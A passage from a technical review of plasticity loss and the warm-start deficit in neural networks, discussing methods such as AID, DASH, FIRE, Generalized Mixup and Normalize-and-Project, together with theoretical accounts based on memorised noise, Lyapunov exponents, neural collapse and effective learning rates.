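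Park and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, supplying each dataset in 10 instalments. AID had the highest test accuracy throughout, whether or not the networks could still train on the earlier data. When the classes of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet arrived in 20 groups, dropout and DASH began ahead of a network retrained from scratch at every stage, but their lead shrank, and only AID kept its lead to the end. They left ReDo and L2 Init out of these tests because Lee and colleagues had found that neither improved generalisation.

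Much of this lead may be unrelated to plasticity. Park and colleagues also trained the same networks on each full dataset for 200 epochs, without changing the data during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 58.1 | 43.0 |
| L2 | 74.2 | 57.4 | 41.7 |
| Dropout | 73.3 | 65.1 | 46.6 |
| AID | 74.8 | 69.0 | 51.9 |

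AID raised test accuracy by 8.8 to 10.9 points on networks that had never been warm-started. In the staged experiments, the networks retrained from scratch did not use AID, so they lacked this advantage. The warm-start comparison on CIFAR-100 is better evidence that AID repairs the deficit, because both the warm-started network and the fresh one use AID. But it covers one network on one dataset, without the wrong labels that Lee and colleagues used.

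The best settings also differed between the two kinds of test. For trainability, Park and colleagues' search mostly selected $p=0.99$, which is close to ordinary ReLU. In the staged generalisation tests with all the earlier data, it selected 0.9 for the small network and 0.7 for the two larger ones, and these lower values mean much more random dropping. So nobody has shown one setting of AID treating both failures in the same network. This doesn't prove that the two failures need different treatment, because the networks and tasks differed too.

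AID's results don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues. AID lets negative values through, which keeps gradients flowing, and it also adds noise that makes memorising harder. It may improve trainability mainly through the gradient flow and generalisation mainly through the noise.

### A reset aimed at trainability

Members of both teams later worked together on another reset. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, argue that mild resets restore little plasticity while strong ones erase useful knowledge, so they look for the smallest change that puts the weights in good condition. For a weight matrix $W$, they measure its condition by

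$$\text{DfI}(W) = \lVert W^\top W - I\rVert_F^2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the double bars, squared, mean the sum of the squared entries. This deviation from isometry is zero when the columns of $W$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The closest matrix to $W$ with this property is

$$\widetilde W = W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}.$$

The change keeps the directions the matrix has learned but makes it stretch them all equally. If $W$ stretched one direction by a factor of 5 and another by 0.2, $\widetilde W$ stretches both by 1. Han and colleagues apply an approximate version to every layer before new data arrives, which adds less than 1% to training time.

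Han and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a low deviation limits the sharpness of the loss, keeps the feature rank high and prevents units from becoming much less active than their neighbours. These are all supposed signs of trainability, but two of them, feature rank and inactive units, did not track test accuracy in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Han and colleagues nevertheless report that FIRE consistently beat both an untreated warm start and standard resets in image classification. Like shrink and perturb, FIRE changes weights throughout the network and undoes their growth, so its benefit for generalisation may not come from improving the indicators that motivated it.

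## Memorised noise as a cause of the warm-start deficit

Warm-started classifiers fit their new training data fully, and Lee and colleagues found that remedies for lost trainability barely improve their test accuracy. Something left over from the first stage must lead them to a worse solution. Berariu and colleagues suspected that the gradients had become too regular. In *DASH* (2024), Baekrok Shin, Junsoo Oh and colleagues instead propose that once a network has memorised details of individual images, it gets no further training signal from those images, so it never learns what they have in common.

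They call such details noise. In a photograph of a cat, the cat's face is a feature because other cat photographs share it, and the grass behind the cat is noise. This noise is in the images and is unrelated to the gradient noise in Berariu and colleagues' hypothesis. A network can lower its training loss by learning features or by memorising noise, but only learning features helps it generalise to new images.

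### A counting model of training

The idea builds on *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022), which analyses gradient descent on images made of feature and noise patches. In each image the noise is stronger than the features, so the gradient from that image mostly pushes the network to memorise the noise. But each image's noise occurs only once, whereas a feature's contributions to the gradient add up across all the images that contain it. A feature can therefore outweigh the noise only if it is common enough.

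Shin and colleagues turned this into a counting rule, because it would be very hard to follow gradient descent itself through a long series of training stages. Their model has no weights. It describes a network only by the features it has learned and the images it has memorised. Training repeats three steps:

1. Among the images that the network does not yet classify, find the most frequent feature that it has not yet learned.
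2. If the number of those images containing the feature is at least $\gamma$, the strength of the noise, learn the feature. Every image with at least $\tau$ learned features now counts as classified and produces no more gradient. Go back to step 1.
3. If the number is below $\gamma$, stop learning features and memorise the noise in all the remaining images.

Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the training set, $\mathcal{N}$ for the images that still produce a gradient, and $\mathcal{V}(x)$ for the features of image $x$. The frequency of feature $v$ is

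$$g(v) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{N}} \mathbb{1}\left[v\in\mathcal{V}(x)\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the image contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The network learns $v$ if $|\mathcal{T}|\,g(v)\geq\gamma$.

Training accuracy always reaches 100%, because the network memorises any training image it can't classify from the features it has learned. It classifies a new image correctly if it has learned at least $\tau$ of the image's features, and otherwise guesses. Memorised noise therefore has no direct effect on how the network classifies test images. It lowers test accuracy only by removing training images from the count before the network has learned all the features it could from them.

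### An example with three batches

Suppose there are ten classes and each new batch of data contains 100 images per class. One learned feature is enough to classify an image ($\tau=1$), and $\gamma=25$. Among the 100 bird images in a batch, 85 show a beak and 20 show a wing. Ten show both, and five show neither. The other classes follow the same pattern.

On the first batch, the network learns the beak, which classifies 85 bird images. Of the 15 left, 10 show a wing. This is fewer than the 25 needed to learn the wing, so the network memorises all 15. When the second batch arrives, the memorised images produce no gradient, and the new batch again contains only 10 unclassified images with a wing. The same happens with every later batch.

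A fresh network that trains on all three batches at once also learns the beak first. This leaves 30 unclassified images with a wing, which is enough for the network to learn the wing too.

| After three batches (invented figures) | Warm start | Fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified images with a wing | 10 at each stage | 30 |
| Features learned | Beak | Beak and wing |
| Bird images memorised | 45 | 15 |
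| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy, with guesses right 10% of the time | 86.5% | 95.5% |

The training deficit is zero and the test deficit is 9 points. After two batches there would have been no deficit, because a fresh network would have counted only 20 wings.

### The theorems

Shin and colleagues prove the general result under two assumptions. The first is that every batch contains $n$ images and that each possible combination of a class's features appears at least once, and the same number of times in every batch, so only the noise differs between batches. The second concerns how often features occur. No two features in a class are equally frequent, which fixes the order of learning, and each class has at least $\tau-1$ features common enough to learn from one batch and at least one too rare for that.

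Let $G$ be the set of features that a network learns from the first batch, and let $h(v;G)$ be the share of a batch's images that contain the feature $v$ but that $G$ does not classify. Feature learning stopped after the first batch, so $n\,h(v;G)<\gamma$ for every feature outside $G$. In the second stage, the old images produce no gradient and the new batch has the same composition as the first, so the number of unclassified images that contain $v$ is again $n\,h(v;G)$, which is below $\gamma$. The same holds for every later batch, so a warm-started network never learns another feature.

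A fresh network trained on $J$ batches starts by learning the same features, but then counts $J\,n\,h(v;G)$ images for each of the others. Let $\delta$ be the largest value of $h(v;G)$ among the features outside $G$. The first theorem states that the warm-started network is never more accurate than the fresh one, and is strictly less accurate when

$$J > \frac{\gamma}{\delta n}.$$

In the example, $\delta n = 10$ and $\gamma = 25$, so the limit is 2.5 and the deficit appears with the third batch. The extra feature must raise accuracy because every combination of features occurs, including the extra feature with exactly $\tau-1$ features that the network has already learned. The warm-started network trains faster, though, because fewer images still produce a gradient when a stage begins.

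The second theorem concerns an ideal method that keeps every learned feature and forgets all memorised noise before each new stage. This method is as accurate as the fresh network, and it trains faster once its features classify some of the old images. At the start of the third stage in the example, it has 45 unclassified bird images, compared with 300 for the fresh network.

### How well the model fits real networks

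The result depends most on the rule that memorised images produce no gradient. If they produced even a little, the counts could build up over the batches until a warm-started network learned the rare feature. In real networks, the gradient from old images becomes small but doesn't vanish. The strict version is too pessimistic, because it implies that a warm-started network gains nothing from new data, whereas Ash and Adams's warm-started ResNet-18 gained about half as much from the new images as a fresh network did.

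The argument also depends on the batches being equal and fairly small. If a later batch contained 25 unclassified images with a wing, a warm-started network would learn the feature from that batch alone. Larger first batches would also leave fewer features below the threshold. This agrees with the finding that the deficit is largest with small first subsets and many stages.

The model is less convincing about the order in which networks learn. In it, the network memorises nothing until it has finished learning features, so a short first stage should do no harm. Yet Berariu and colleagues found damage after five to ten epochs, before the network had fitted all its images. Real networks probably learn features and memorise noise at the same time.

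The counting model helps explain an odd result from 2020 that Shin and colleagues cite. Igl and colleagues found that networks generalised better after first training on randomly labelled images than after first training on a small, correctly labelled part of the dataset. In the model, when a memorised image's label is corrected, the network gets the image wrong again and the image returns to the count, while an image whose label was already correct stays memorised. Lee and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. Their networks trained first either on all the images with half the labels randomised or on a tenth of the images with correct labels. Starting with the noisy full dataset worked better on Tiny ImageNet and marginally better on CIFAR-10, but worse on CIFAR-100.

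The account also fits the observation that logistic regression has almost no deficit. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* proves that non-linear networks may memorise noise even when the features are strong, while linear ones do so only when the features are much weaker relative to the noise. However, convexity also explains why logistic regression has almost no deficit, so this observation doesn't favour either explanation.

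The model has no learning rate or optimiser, so it can't explain why a higher learning rate in the second stage reduced the deficit in Berariu and colleagues' experiment and removed it in Pawlak's. Large steps might overwrite memorised noise, but testing that idea in theory would require analysing the actual training dynamics. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) tracks feature learning and noise memorisation during gradient descent on a sequence of tasks, and finds that the ratio of signal to noise determines which of the two gets ahead. The paper is about replaying old data, but it suggests that a similar analysis of warm starts may be feasible.

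### Remedies designed for changing data

If memorised noise causes the warm-start deficit, remedies for lost trainability should not remove the deficit. Shin and colleagues tested this in an appendix using L2 Init, layer resets and layer normalisation, three methods designed for data whose distribution changes. They added data in stages but drew it all from the same distribution.

None of the three methods closed the test deficit. L2 Init came closest, in a VGG-16 trained with SGD, where it raised the warm-started network's test accuracy from 78.93% to 82.79%, against 84.19% for a fresh network. That removed nearly three-quarters of the deficit in this one case, possibly by erasing some of the memorised noise. L2 Init pulls the weights toward their initial values, and a memorised image does little to counteract this pull at first because its gradient is close to zero.

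### Shrinking weights according to their direction

No one can carry out the ideal method exactly, because a real network does not store features and noise in separate places. Direction-aware shrinking (DASH) is an attempt to approximate it. Before each new stage, it computes the loss gradient on the old and new data and combines the results into an average, $\bar g$. It then compares each weight vector $\theta$, such as the weights into one unit, with the direction in which gradient descent would move it:

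$$\theta \leftarrow \theta\cdot\max\{\lambda,\ \cos(\theta,-\bar g)\}.$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the smallest fraction of its length that a vector can keep. With $\lambda=0.3$, a vector with a cosine of 0.9 keeps 90% of its length, while vectors with cosines of 0.1 and −0.5 both keep 30%.

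The cosine is used to distinguish features from memorised noise. New images contain the same features as old ones, so the average gradient should continue to point in the direction of a useful feature. The noise of one old image does not recur in the new data, so the average gradient should not point in the direction of a vector that encodes it.

Shrink and perturb scales all the weights equally, which leaves the balance between features and noise unchanged. DASH changes that balance by shrinking some vectors more than others. Memorised noise may also explain why Ash and Adams gained nothing by shrinking the last layer alone. Shrinking that layer restores the gradients from old images, but the noise memorised in earlier layers survives, and the network can fit those images again by scaling the last layer back up.

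In wide layers, DASH may be close to uniform shrinking, which uses the same factor for every vector. Two unrelated vectors with $d$ entries typically have a cosine of magnitude about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.04 for 512 entries, so the floor $\lambda$ may set the factor for most vectors. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026), which reuses the weights of a small language model to start a larger one, keeps a single shrinkage factor because it works with any architecture and any way of enlarging the network.

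### Tiny ImageNet in 50 portions

Shin and colleagues divided Tiny ImageNet into 50 portions and trained a ResNet-18 with SGD after adding each one. Each portion contains 2,000 images, or about ten per class, so the network has little chance to learn more than the most common features in the first stages. They trained the network to 99.9% training accuracy at every stage, which almost rules out a training deficit. They averaged the results over three runs.

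| Method | Final test accuracy | Training steps in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh network | 25.69% | 30,237 |
| Warm start | 9.57% | 3,388 |
| Shrink and perturb | 34.34% | 13,815 |
| DASH | 46.11% | 8,341 |

The ordinary warm start scored 16 points below the fresh network on the test set. DASH scored 20 points above the fresh network in little more than a quarter of the steps, and it beat shrink and perturb on both test score and number of steps.

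DASH does far better than the theory allows, since even the ideal method can only match a fresh network. Its advantage probably reflects the general regularising effect that Zaidi and colleagues found in shrink and perturb. In the 50-stage experiment, DASH shrinks the weights 49 times, while the fresh network trains without shrinking. A fairer comparison would apply DASH repeatedly to a network that had the full dataset from the start.

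Shin and colleagues also tested DASH on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using VGG-16 and a fully connected network as well, and reported that it improved accuracy and training time. But under standard training, with augmentation, weight decay and a learning-rate schedule, DASH no longer beat a freshly initialised network.

The noise account could explain why the warm-start deficit also shrinks under standard training. Random crops and flips make an image's background harder to memorise but mostly preserve its features. If the deficit comes from memorised noise, this augmentation should prevent much of it. These runs don't prove the point because Shin and colleagues also changed the learning rate and weight decay, and Pawlak's results suggest that the learning rate matters a great deal.

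### Later tests of DASH

Other groups have since used DASH as a baseline, with mixed results. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, where data arrived in ten instalments, DASH matched or beat retraining from scratch on some datasets. In tests where each stage introduced new classes, DASH's early lead shrank. The theory behind DASH doesn't cover these tests, because it assumes that every batch contains the same mixture of features.

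In 2026, Han and colleagues compared DASH with FIRE by training networks on 10% of a dataset and then on all of it. FIRE did better with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet. DASH did better with a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, which they took as a sign that using the data to guide a reset may especially help transformers.

Han and colleagues also found that when the data arrived in stages, accuracy dropped sharply just after each use of DASH, whereas FIRE caused little or no drop. DASH also moved the weights further than the other resets for which they measured this. The ideal method would forget only noise, which does not help with new images, so it would cause no drop in test accuracy. DASH therefore seems to erase some useful features as well, which the network then has to relearn. All the earlier data remained available in these experiments, so they do not show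 how much DASH would lose without it.

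## Collapsed and over-stretched representations in one network

Most of the experiments so far found one failure at a time, but in *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang and colleagues find both in the same continual-learning benchmarks. They trace the failures to opposite distortions of a network's representation, the outputs of its last hidden layer. In some regions, the network represents different images so similarly that it can't learn to separate them. In others, it magnifies small differences between images so much that it can fit almost any labels, but what it learns from one image no longer applies to similar ones.

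### How strongly a network stretches its inputs

Physicists use finite-time Lyapunov exponents to measure how fast nearby points in a chaotic system, such as two particles in a moving fluid, drift apart. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, applied them to networks by treating each layer as one step in time. If an input $x$ changes by a small amount $\delta x$, the outputs of layer $\ell$ change by

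$$\delta x^{(\ell)} = D^{(\ell)}W^{(\ell)}\cdots D^{(1)}W^{(1)}\,\delta x = J_\ell(x)\,\delta x,$$

where each $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and each $D$ holds the slopes of its activation functions at that input. The largest singular value of $J_\ell(x)$, written $\Lambda_1(x)$, is the factor by which the network stretches a change in the most sensitive direction. The exponent is the logarithm of this factor, averaged over the layers:

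$$\lambda(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\log\Lambda_1(x).$$

Wang and colleagues measure the exponent from the input layer to the representation. If ten layers magnify a small change 100 times, the exponent is $\ln(100)/10 \approx 0.46$, and if they shrink it to a hundredth of its size, the exponent is −0.46. The formula uses the most sensitive direction, so a strongly negative exponent means that every small change to the image shrinks, while a positive exponent may mean that changes grow in only one direction.

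Any classifier has to shrink some differences between inputs and stretch others. Storm and colleagues trained a narrow, deep network on MNIST digits, with 16 hidden layers of 20 units each, and measured its Lyapunov exponents, which describe how strongly the network stretches small differences between inputs. The exponents were very small or negative in the middle of each digit's cluster and much larger between clusters. When they gradually altered an image of a 9 to turn it into a 4, the exponent rose near the boundary between the two digits and fell again beyond it. Test errors were also more common where exponents were high.

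The exponents also affect training because the error signal travels back through the same weights and slopes. Where a network shrinks changes in its input, it also tends to shrink the gradients, so images in that region produce only small weight updates.

### Collapse within classes and stretching between them

Wang and colleagues' explanation starts from neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. If training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, the representations of each class converge on their average, and the class averages spread out evenly. To analyse this process, Wang and colleagues use the unconstrained features model, which treats the representations as free variables and leaves out the layers that produce them.

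Collapse does no obvious harm on a single task, but collapsed regions accumulate over a sequence of tasks. Wang and colleagues describe a type 1 loss of plasticity, in which the representations of a new task fall near regions that earlier tasks collapsed. The exponents there are highly negative, so the representations of the new images become nearly identical and the network can't separate them. Training and test accuracy both drop sharply, which makes this a loss of trainability, like that of Network A in the invented example at the start.

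The regions between classes also stretch further with each task. Type 2 occurs when the representations of a new task fall near over-stretched regions, where the exponents are highly positive. Even very similar images land far apart there, so the network can easily separate them under almost any labelling, and training accuracy stays high. But an unseen image also lands far from the training images it resembles, so test accuracy falls. Network B and the warm-started classifiers both show this pattern. Over-stretching could also explain the test deficit without relying on memorised noise cutting off the training signal.

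### Small networks and Continual ImageNet

Wang and colleagues predicted from this theory that type 1 would be more likely if the representation has few dimensions, and type 2 if it has many. They tested this with two toy networks, one with a low-dimensional representation layer and one with a high-dimensional one. The low-dimensional network lost both training and test accuracy, while the high-dimensional network lost only test accuracy.

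The result supports the link between the exponents and the two failures, but it is weaker evidence that the exponents cause them. A larger representation layer also gives the network more weights to memorise images with, and that alone could keep training accuracy high. Storm and colleagues found that, on a single task, the ridges of high exponents between classes faded as they widened all the hidden layers, because a wide network can separate the classes without stretching the boundary much. The two results are compatible, since Wang and colleagues varied the representation layer and trained on many tasks, but width alone doesn't determine how much a network stretches its representations.

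Wang and colleagues found both types, and mixtures of them, on real datasets. Their benchmarks include Continual ImageNet, where either failure could explain the falling test accuracies that Dohare and colleagues reported. According to Wang and colleagues, both can impair a network's performance at the same time.

When a network has both problems, test accuracy alone is easy to misread. Suppose, for illustration, that a fresh network scores 99% in training and 80% on test, while a previously trained one scores 90% and 66%. The previously trained network is 14 points worse on test: 9 points come from its lower training accuracy and 5 from a wider gap between training and test. A remedy that only restored trainability might recover up to 9 points and appear to fix most of the problem, even though the over-stretching would be as bad as before.

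### Generalized Mixup

Wang and colleagues' remedy changes the training data instead of the weights. It extends Mixup, an established form of data augmentation that blends pairs of images and their labels:

$$\tilde x = m\,x_i + (1-m)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = m\,y_i + (1-m)\,y_j,$$

with $m$ between 0 and 1. An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". To fit such blends, the network's output has to change gradually from one class to the other instead of jumping at a boundary. Wang and colleagues call this inter-class Mixup and find that it suppresses type 2 by making the boundaries more linear.

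Ordinary Mixup does little against collapse within a class. A blend of two cat images is still labelled "cat", so the network can fit it by mapping all cat images to the same point. Intra-class Mixup combines images of the same class using different labels. The network can fit these labels only if it keeps the images apart. This expands the region the class occupies and mitigates type 1. Wang and colleagues report that the combined method, Generalized Mixup, performed best across their continual-learning benchmarks, including over long sequences of tasks.

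One training procedure can therefore treat both failures, but it uses a separate component for each. As with dropout and shrink-and-perturb, part of its advantage may come from general regularisation that would also help a fresh network.

If the two failures have opposite causes, a remedy that changes the stretching by the same amount everywhere, such as shrinking the weights, should help with one and worsen the other. In a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, multiplying every weight by 0.6 adds $\ln 0.6 \approx -0.51$ to every exponent. This would reduce the stretching in over-stretched regions but make collapsed regions worse, which may be why shrinking works well on warm-started classifiers, whose trainability is intact. Han and colleagues' reset, FIRE, changes each weight matrix so that it neither stretches nor shrinks any direction. In principle, that should raise very negative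 exponents and lower very positive ones. Measuring the exponents before and after each kind of reset would be a good test of Wang and colleagues' theory.

### Does more collapse mean less plasticity?

An earlier attempt to link neural collapse to plasticity produced less tidy results. Bonifazi, Chalas and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Understand Plasticity Through Neural Collapse?*, measured collapse with the ratio

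$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how much the representations vary within classes, and $\Sigma_B^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of the matrix that describes how much they vary between classes. A lower value means more collapse.

Bonifazi and colleagues trained a small network on 140 permuted-MNIST tasks. Training accuracy fell along the sequence while NC1 rose, with a correlation of −0.94 between the two, so the network became less collapsed as it lost trainability. They point out that this relationship is almost true by definition, because a network that misclassifies many images can't have gathered each class around its average.

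NC1 and the Lyapunov exponent measure different things, so this need not contradict Wang and colleagues' type 1. If a network squeezes all the images of a new task together regardless of class, variation within and between classes may shrink by the same proportion. NC1 would then stay the same, but the Lyapunov exponent would reflect the squeeze.

Bonifazi and colleagues varied how long the network trained on the first task, from 1 to 100 epochs. Longer training increased collapse until NC1 levelled off, but the loss of plasticity kept growing. When they stopped training at chosen levels of NC1, those levels had a correlation of −0.99 with the number of epochs needed to reach them, but only 0.60 with performance on the second task. Long training may therefore cause both collapse and lost plasticity without one causing the other.

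Their warm-start experiment showed a similar pattern for generalisation. A ResNet-18 trained on half of CIFAR-10 and then on all of it until it reached 99% training accuracy, so there was almost no room for a training deficit. During the first 100 epochs of the first stage, more collapse was associated with lower final test accuracy. After that, collapse continued but test accuracy stayed roughly constant. In this case collapse accompanied a failure of generalisation, whereas Wang and colleagues associate it with lost trainability.

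To test whether collapse causes some of the damage, Bonifazi and colleagues added an NC1 term to the first-stage loss. Final test accuracy improved, though less than with shrink and perturb. They describe the term as a way to reduce collapse, and take the result as a hint that collapse does cause some of the damage. However, the loss they print is the cross-entropy plus $0.05\times\text{NC1}$, and minimising it would lower NC1 and so encourage collapse. Unless the sign is a misprint, the result is evidence against their interpretation. The term also improved test accuracy on the first half of the data, so it may simply be a useful regulariser.

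### Regions that gradient descent cannot leave

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* that training can enter regions of weight space that gradient descent cannot leave. This could explain why a collapsed network stays unable to learn when a new task requires more varied features. Collapse alone doesn't explain it, because gradient descent might be expected to rebuild those features.

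They define such a region as a surface $\mathcal{M}$ within the space of all possible weights, with fewer dimensions than the whole space, on which the gradient always points along the surface:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)\in T_\theta\mathcal{M}\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\mathcal{M}.$$

Here $T_\theta\mathcal{M}$ is the set of directions along the surface at $\theta$. Training that follows the gradient exactly stays on the surface. A finite step could still leave a curved surface, but not a flat one. Joudaki and colleagues focus on flat traps that persist whatever the data are, since these would keep the network stuck through every later task.

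They prove that two kinds of units create such traps. Frozen units, which are dead ReLU units and their counterparts under other activation functions, have incoming weights that never change. Cloned units always produce the same output as each other. In the simplest case, two units have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights. They then receive identical gradients and updates, so they remain copies forever and give the network only the flexibility of one unit.

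Earlier work required clones to have identical weights. Joudaki and colleagues show that, when a network's units are divided into groups, the units in a group stay clones even if their individual weights differ, as long as they all receive the same total weight from each of the other groups and send the same total weight to each. The result also holds for momentum and Adam, provided the optimiser is reset when cloning begins. Weight decay can break some of the symmetries.

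To check the theorem, they trained a network, built a wider version with several copies of each original unit, and continued training both on the same task. With SGD or Adam, the wide network stayed within the limits of the narrow one. In fully connected networks, adding noise equal to 1% of the gradient's size for a single step was enough for the wide network to start moving beyond those limits. Dropout also worked, because it switches off different copies at different times. Vision transformers moved beyond the limits after a small disturbance, but not far.

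These escapes limit how much the theorem explains. The proof applies to units that are exactly frozen or exactly cloned, while units in ordinary training are usually only close to frozen or cloned. Whether a network near a trap drifts in or out depends on the trap's stability, which the theorem doesn't establish. Joudaki and colleagues found that many traps are unstable or resemble saddles. An unstable trap might still hold a network for an entire task if the surrounding loss surface is flat enough.

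### How compression could lead to traps

Joudaki and colleagues also suggest why networks approach these regions. Late in training, features settle into a few directions, with one pattern for each class. This low-rank structure makes the classes easy to separate and, they argue, helps generalisation when the data stay fixed. But it also makes many units carry the same information, which brings the network close to a cloning trap.

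The mathematical part of the argument concerns correlations between units. Let $C$ be the matrix of correlations between the pre-activations in a layer. Its effective rank is $r_{\text{in}} = (\operatorname{tr}C)^2/\lVert C\rVert_F^2$, which is high if the units vary independently and 1 if they are all copies. An activation function $\phi$ changes the correlations. With $r_{\text{out}}$ for the effective rank afterwards, Joudaki and colleagues prove that

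$$r_{\text{out}} \geq r_{\text{in}}\left(1+\gamma_\phi\,\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2(1-C_{ij}^2)}{\lVert C\rVert_F^2}\right).$$

The constant $\gamma_\phi$ measures how strongly the activation function decorrelates its inputs. It is zero for a linear function and about 0.15 for ReLU. Two units with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective rank of 1.6, and ReLU raises this rank by at least 2.3% according to the formula.

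The sum on the right is zero only if every correlation is 0, 1 or −1. So if the rank has stopped rising from layer to layer, each pair of units must be uncorrelated, clones or mirror images. Dead units are connected to this result through $\gamma_\phi$, which increases as ReLU's inputs become more negative. Lowering a network's pre-activations could therefore make its features more varied, at the risk of freezing its units.

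The theorem assumes that the pre-activations are normally distributed and that the activation's output has mean 0 and variance 1. Trained networks need not satisfy either condition. More importantly, a layer whose units are all uncorrelated also meets the requirement for a stable rank, and that is the opposite of a cloning trap. The theorem only describes what an activation function does to given inputs, so the tendency toward duplicates has to come from neural collapse, and the account of dead units needs a separate reason why training would favour decorrelation.

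### Does generalising now make later learning harder?

Joudaki and colleagues trained four kinds of network, from fully connected ones to vision transformers, on 40 five-class tasks drawn from Tiny ImageNet. As training accuracy declined, dead or duplicate units became more common and the rank of the features fell, though the extent varied by architecture. Normalisation layers generally kept the rank higher and the units more active, but they couldn't separate units that were already duplicates.

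Joudaki and colleagues also tested whether a network could recover, using a stream of five million examples whose target function kept changing. Under SGD, the rank fell and the online loss rose. Both trends reversed when they switched to continual backpropagation halfway through. Dropout, which had easily separated the artificial clones, gave mixed results on this stream and sometimes did harm.

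These experiments support the link between low rank and poor trainability, but they don't test whether the same low rank improves generalisation on the current task, which the proposed conflict also requires. Neural collapse describes how a network represents its training images, and a sufficiently flexible network could collapse randomly labelled images too, even though there would be nothing to generalise. A direct test would vary how far a network compresses its features on one task, then measure its test accuracy on that task and its training accuracy on the next.

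Rank is also an imperfect guide to trainability. Jiuqi Wang and colleagues, who proposed optimisation readiness, prove this for both classification and regression. In their classification example, half of $n$ inputs belong to each of two new classes, and every hidden unit has the same average output on both classes. With 100 inputs, the effective rank is 98.6, close to the maximum, yet the features lack the difference in averages that the new task requires. Gradient descent on all the inputs together makes no progress. Training on small batches might, because the gradients of individual inputs cancel only when all of them are included. In the regression example, training stays stuck at any batch size.

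A high rank might still help when combined with something else. Prakash and colleagues' rank reward, for example, helped when they paired it with weight decay. This result fits Joudaki and colleagues' view that networks need varied features to learn new tasks, but it suggests that variety alone is not enough.

The conflict, if real, is between test accuracy on the current task and trainability on the next. It doesn't imply that fitting a new task comes at the expense of generalising on it. A network could compress its features while it learns one task and have their variety restored before the next, for example by shrink and perturb. Bonifazi and colleagues note that in practice this requires knowing when the task will change. Continual backpropagation avoids this requirement by replacing units throughout training, but it may interrupt useful compression. Joudaki and colleagues leave open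 whether a network that escapes from a trap can generalise as well as a fresh network.

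## Raising the effective learning rate to treat both failures

Resetting the learning rate removed the warm-start deficit in Pawlak's experiment. When Clare Lyle and colleagues repeatedly relabelled CIFAR-10, the network's weights grew as it lost trainability. These results may be connected, because in a network with normalisation layers each update has less effect as the weights grow. Lyle and various co-authors have used this connection to design a remedy for each failure.

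### Why larger weights learn more slowly

A normalisation layer divides its inputs by their overall size. If all the weights just before it double, its inputs double too, and the division cancels the change. The loss as a function of these weights $\theta$ therefore satisfies $\mathcal{L}(c\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for any positive $c$. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) describes the consequences for training.

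Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

so doubling the weights halves the gradient. Now write $\theta = \lVert\theta\rVert u$, where $u$ has length 1. Only the direction $u$ affects the network's output. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ leads to

$$\lVert\theta\rVert u - \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\nabla\mathcal{L}(u) = \lVert\theta\rVert\left(u - \frac{\eta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\nabla\mathcal{L}(u)\right).$$

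The network therefore learns as if its weights had length 1 and its learning rate were $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which is called the effective learning rate. One factor of $\lVert\theta\rVert$ arises because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, and the other because a long vector turns less than a short one when both move the same distance. Adam and similar optimisers divide the gradient by its recent size, which cancels the first factor and leaves $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert$.

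Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the length of the weights doubles from 10 to 20. Under gradient descent the effective rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00025, and under an Adam-like optimiser from 0.01 to 0.005. An engineer would have to multiply the learning rate by four to undo the first drop and by two to undo the second.

Weights in such a network tend to grow on their own. Moving along $\theta$ doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to $\theta$, and by Pythagoras's theorem every gradient step makes the weights longer. If they start at length 1 and each step has length 0.01, their squared length rises by 0.0001 per step, and their length doubles after 30,000 steps.

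Weight decay counteracts this growth. Van Laarhoven points out that in a normalised network the penalty doesn't make the learned function simpler, because the weights can shrink without changing the output. It mainly keeps the effective rate up. When growth and decay balance under gradient descent, the length of the weights is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, so the effective rate is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. (The paper gives $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$, which doesn't follow from its own formula for the length.) Shrink and perturb has a similar side effect, since multiplying the weights by 0.6 raises the effective rate of gradient descent in the normalised layers by a factor of $1/0.6^2 \approx 2.8$.

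### Normalize-and-Project

Van Laarhoven also suggested simply fixing the length of the weights. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, turned this idea into a method for data that changes, called Normalize-and-Project. It puts layer normalisation before every activation function and regularly rescales each weight matrix to its initial length:

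$$W \leftarrow W\,\frac{\lVert W_0\rVert_F}{\lVert W\rVert_F}.$$

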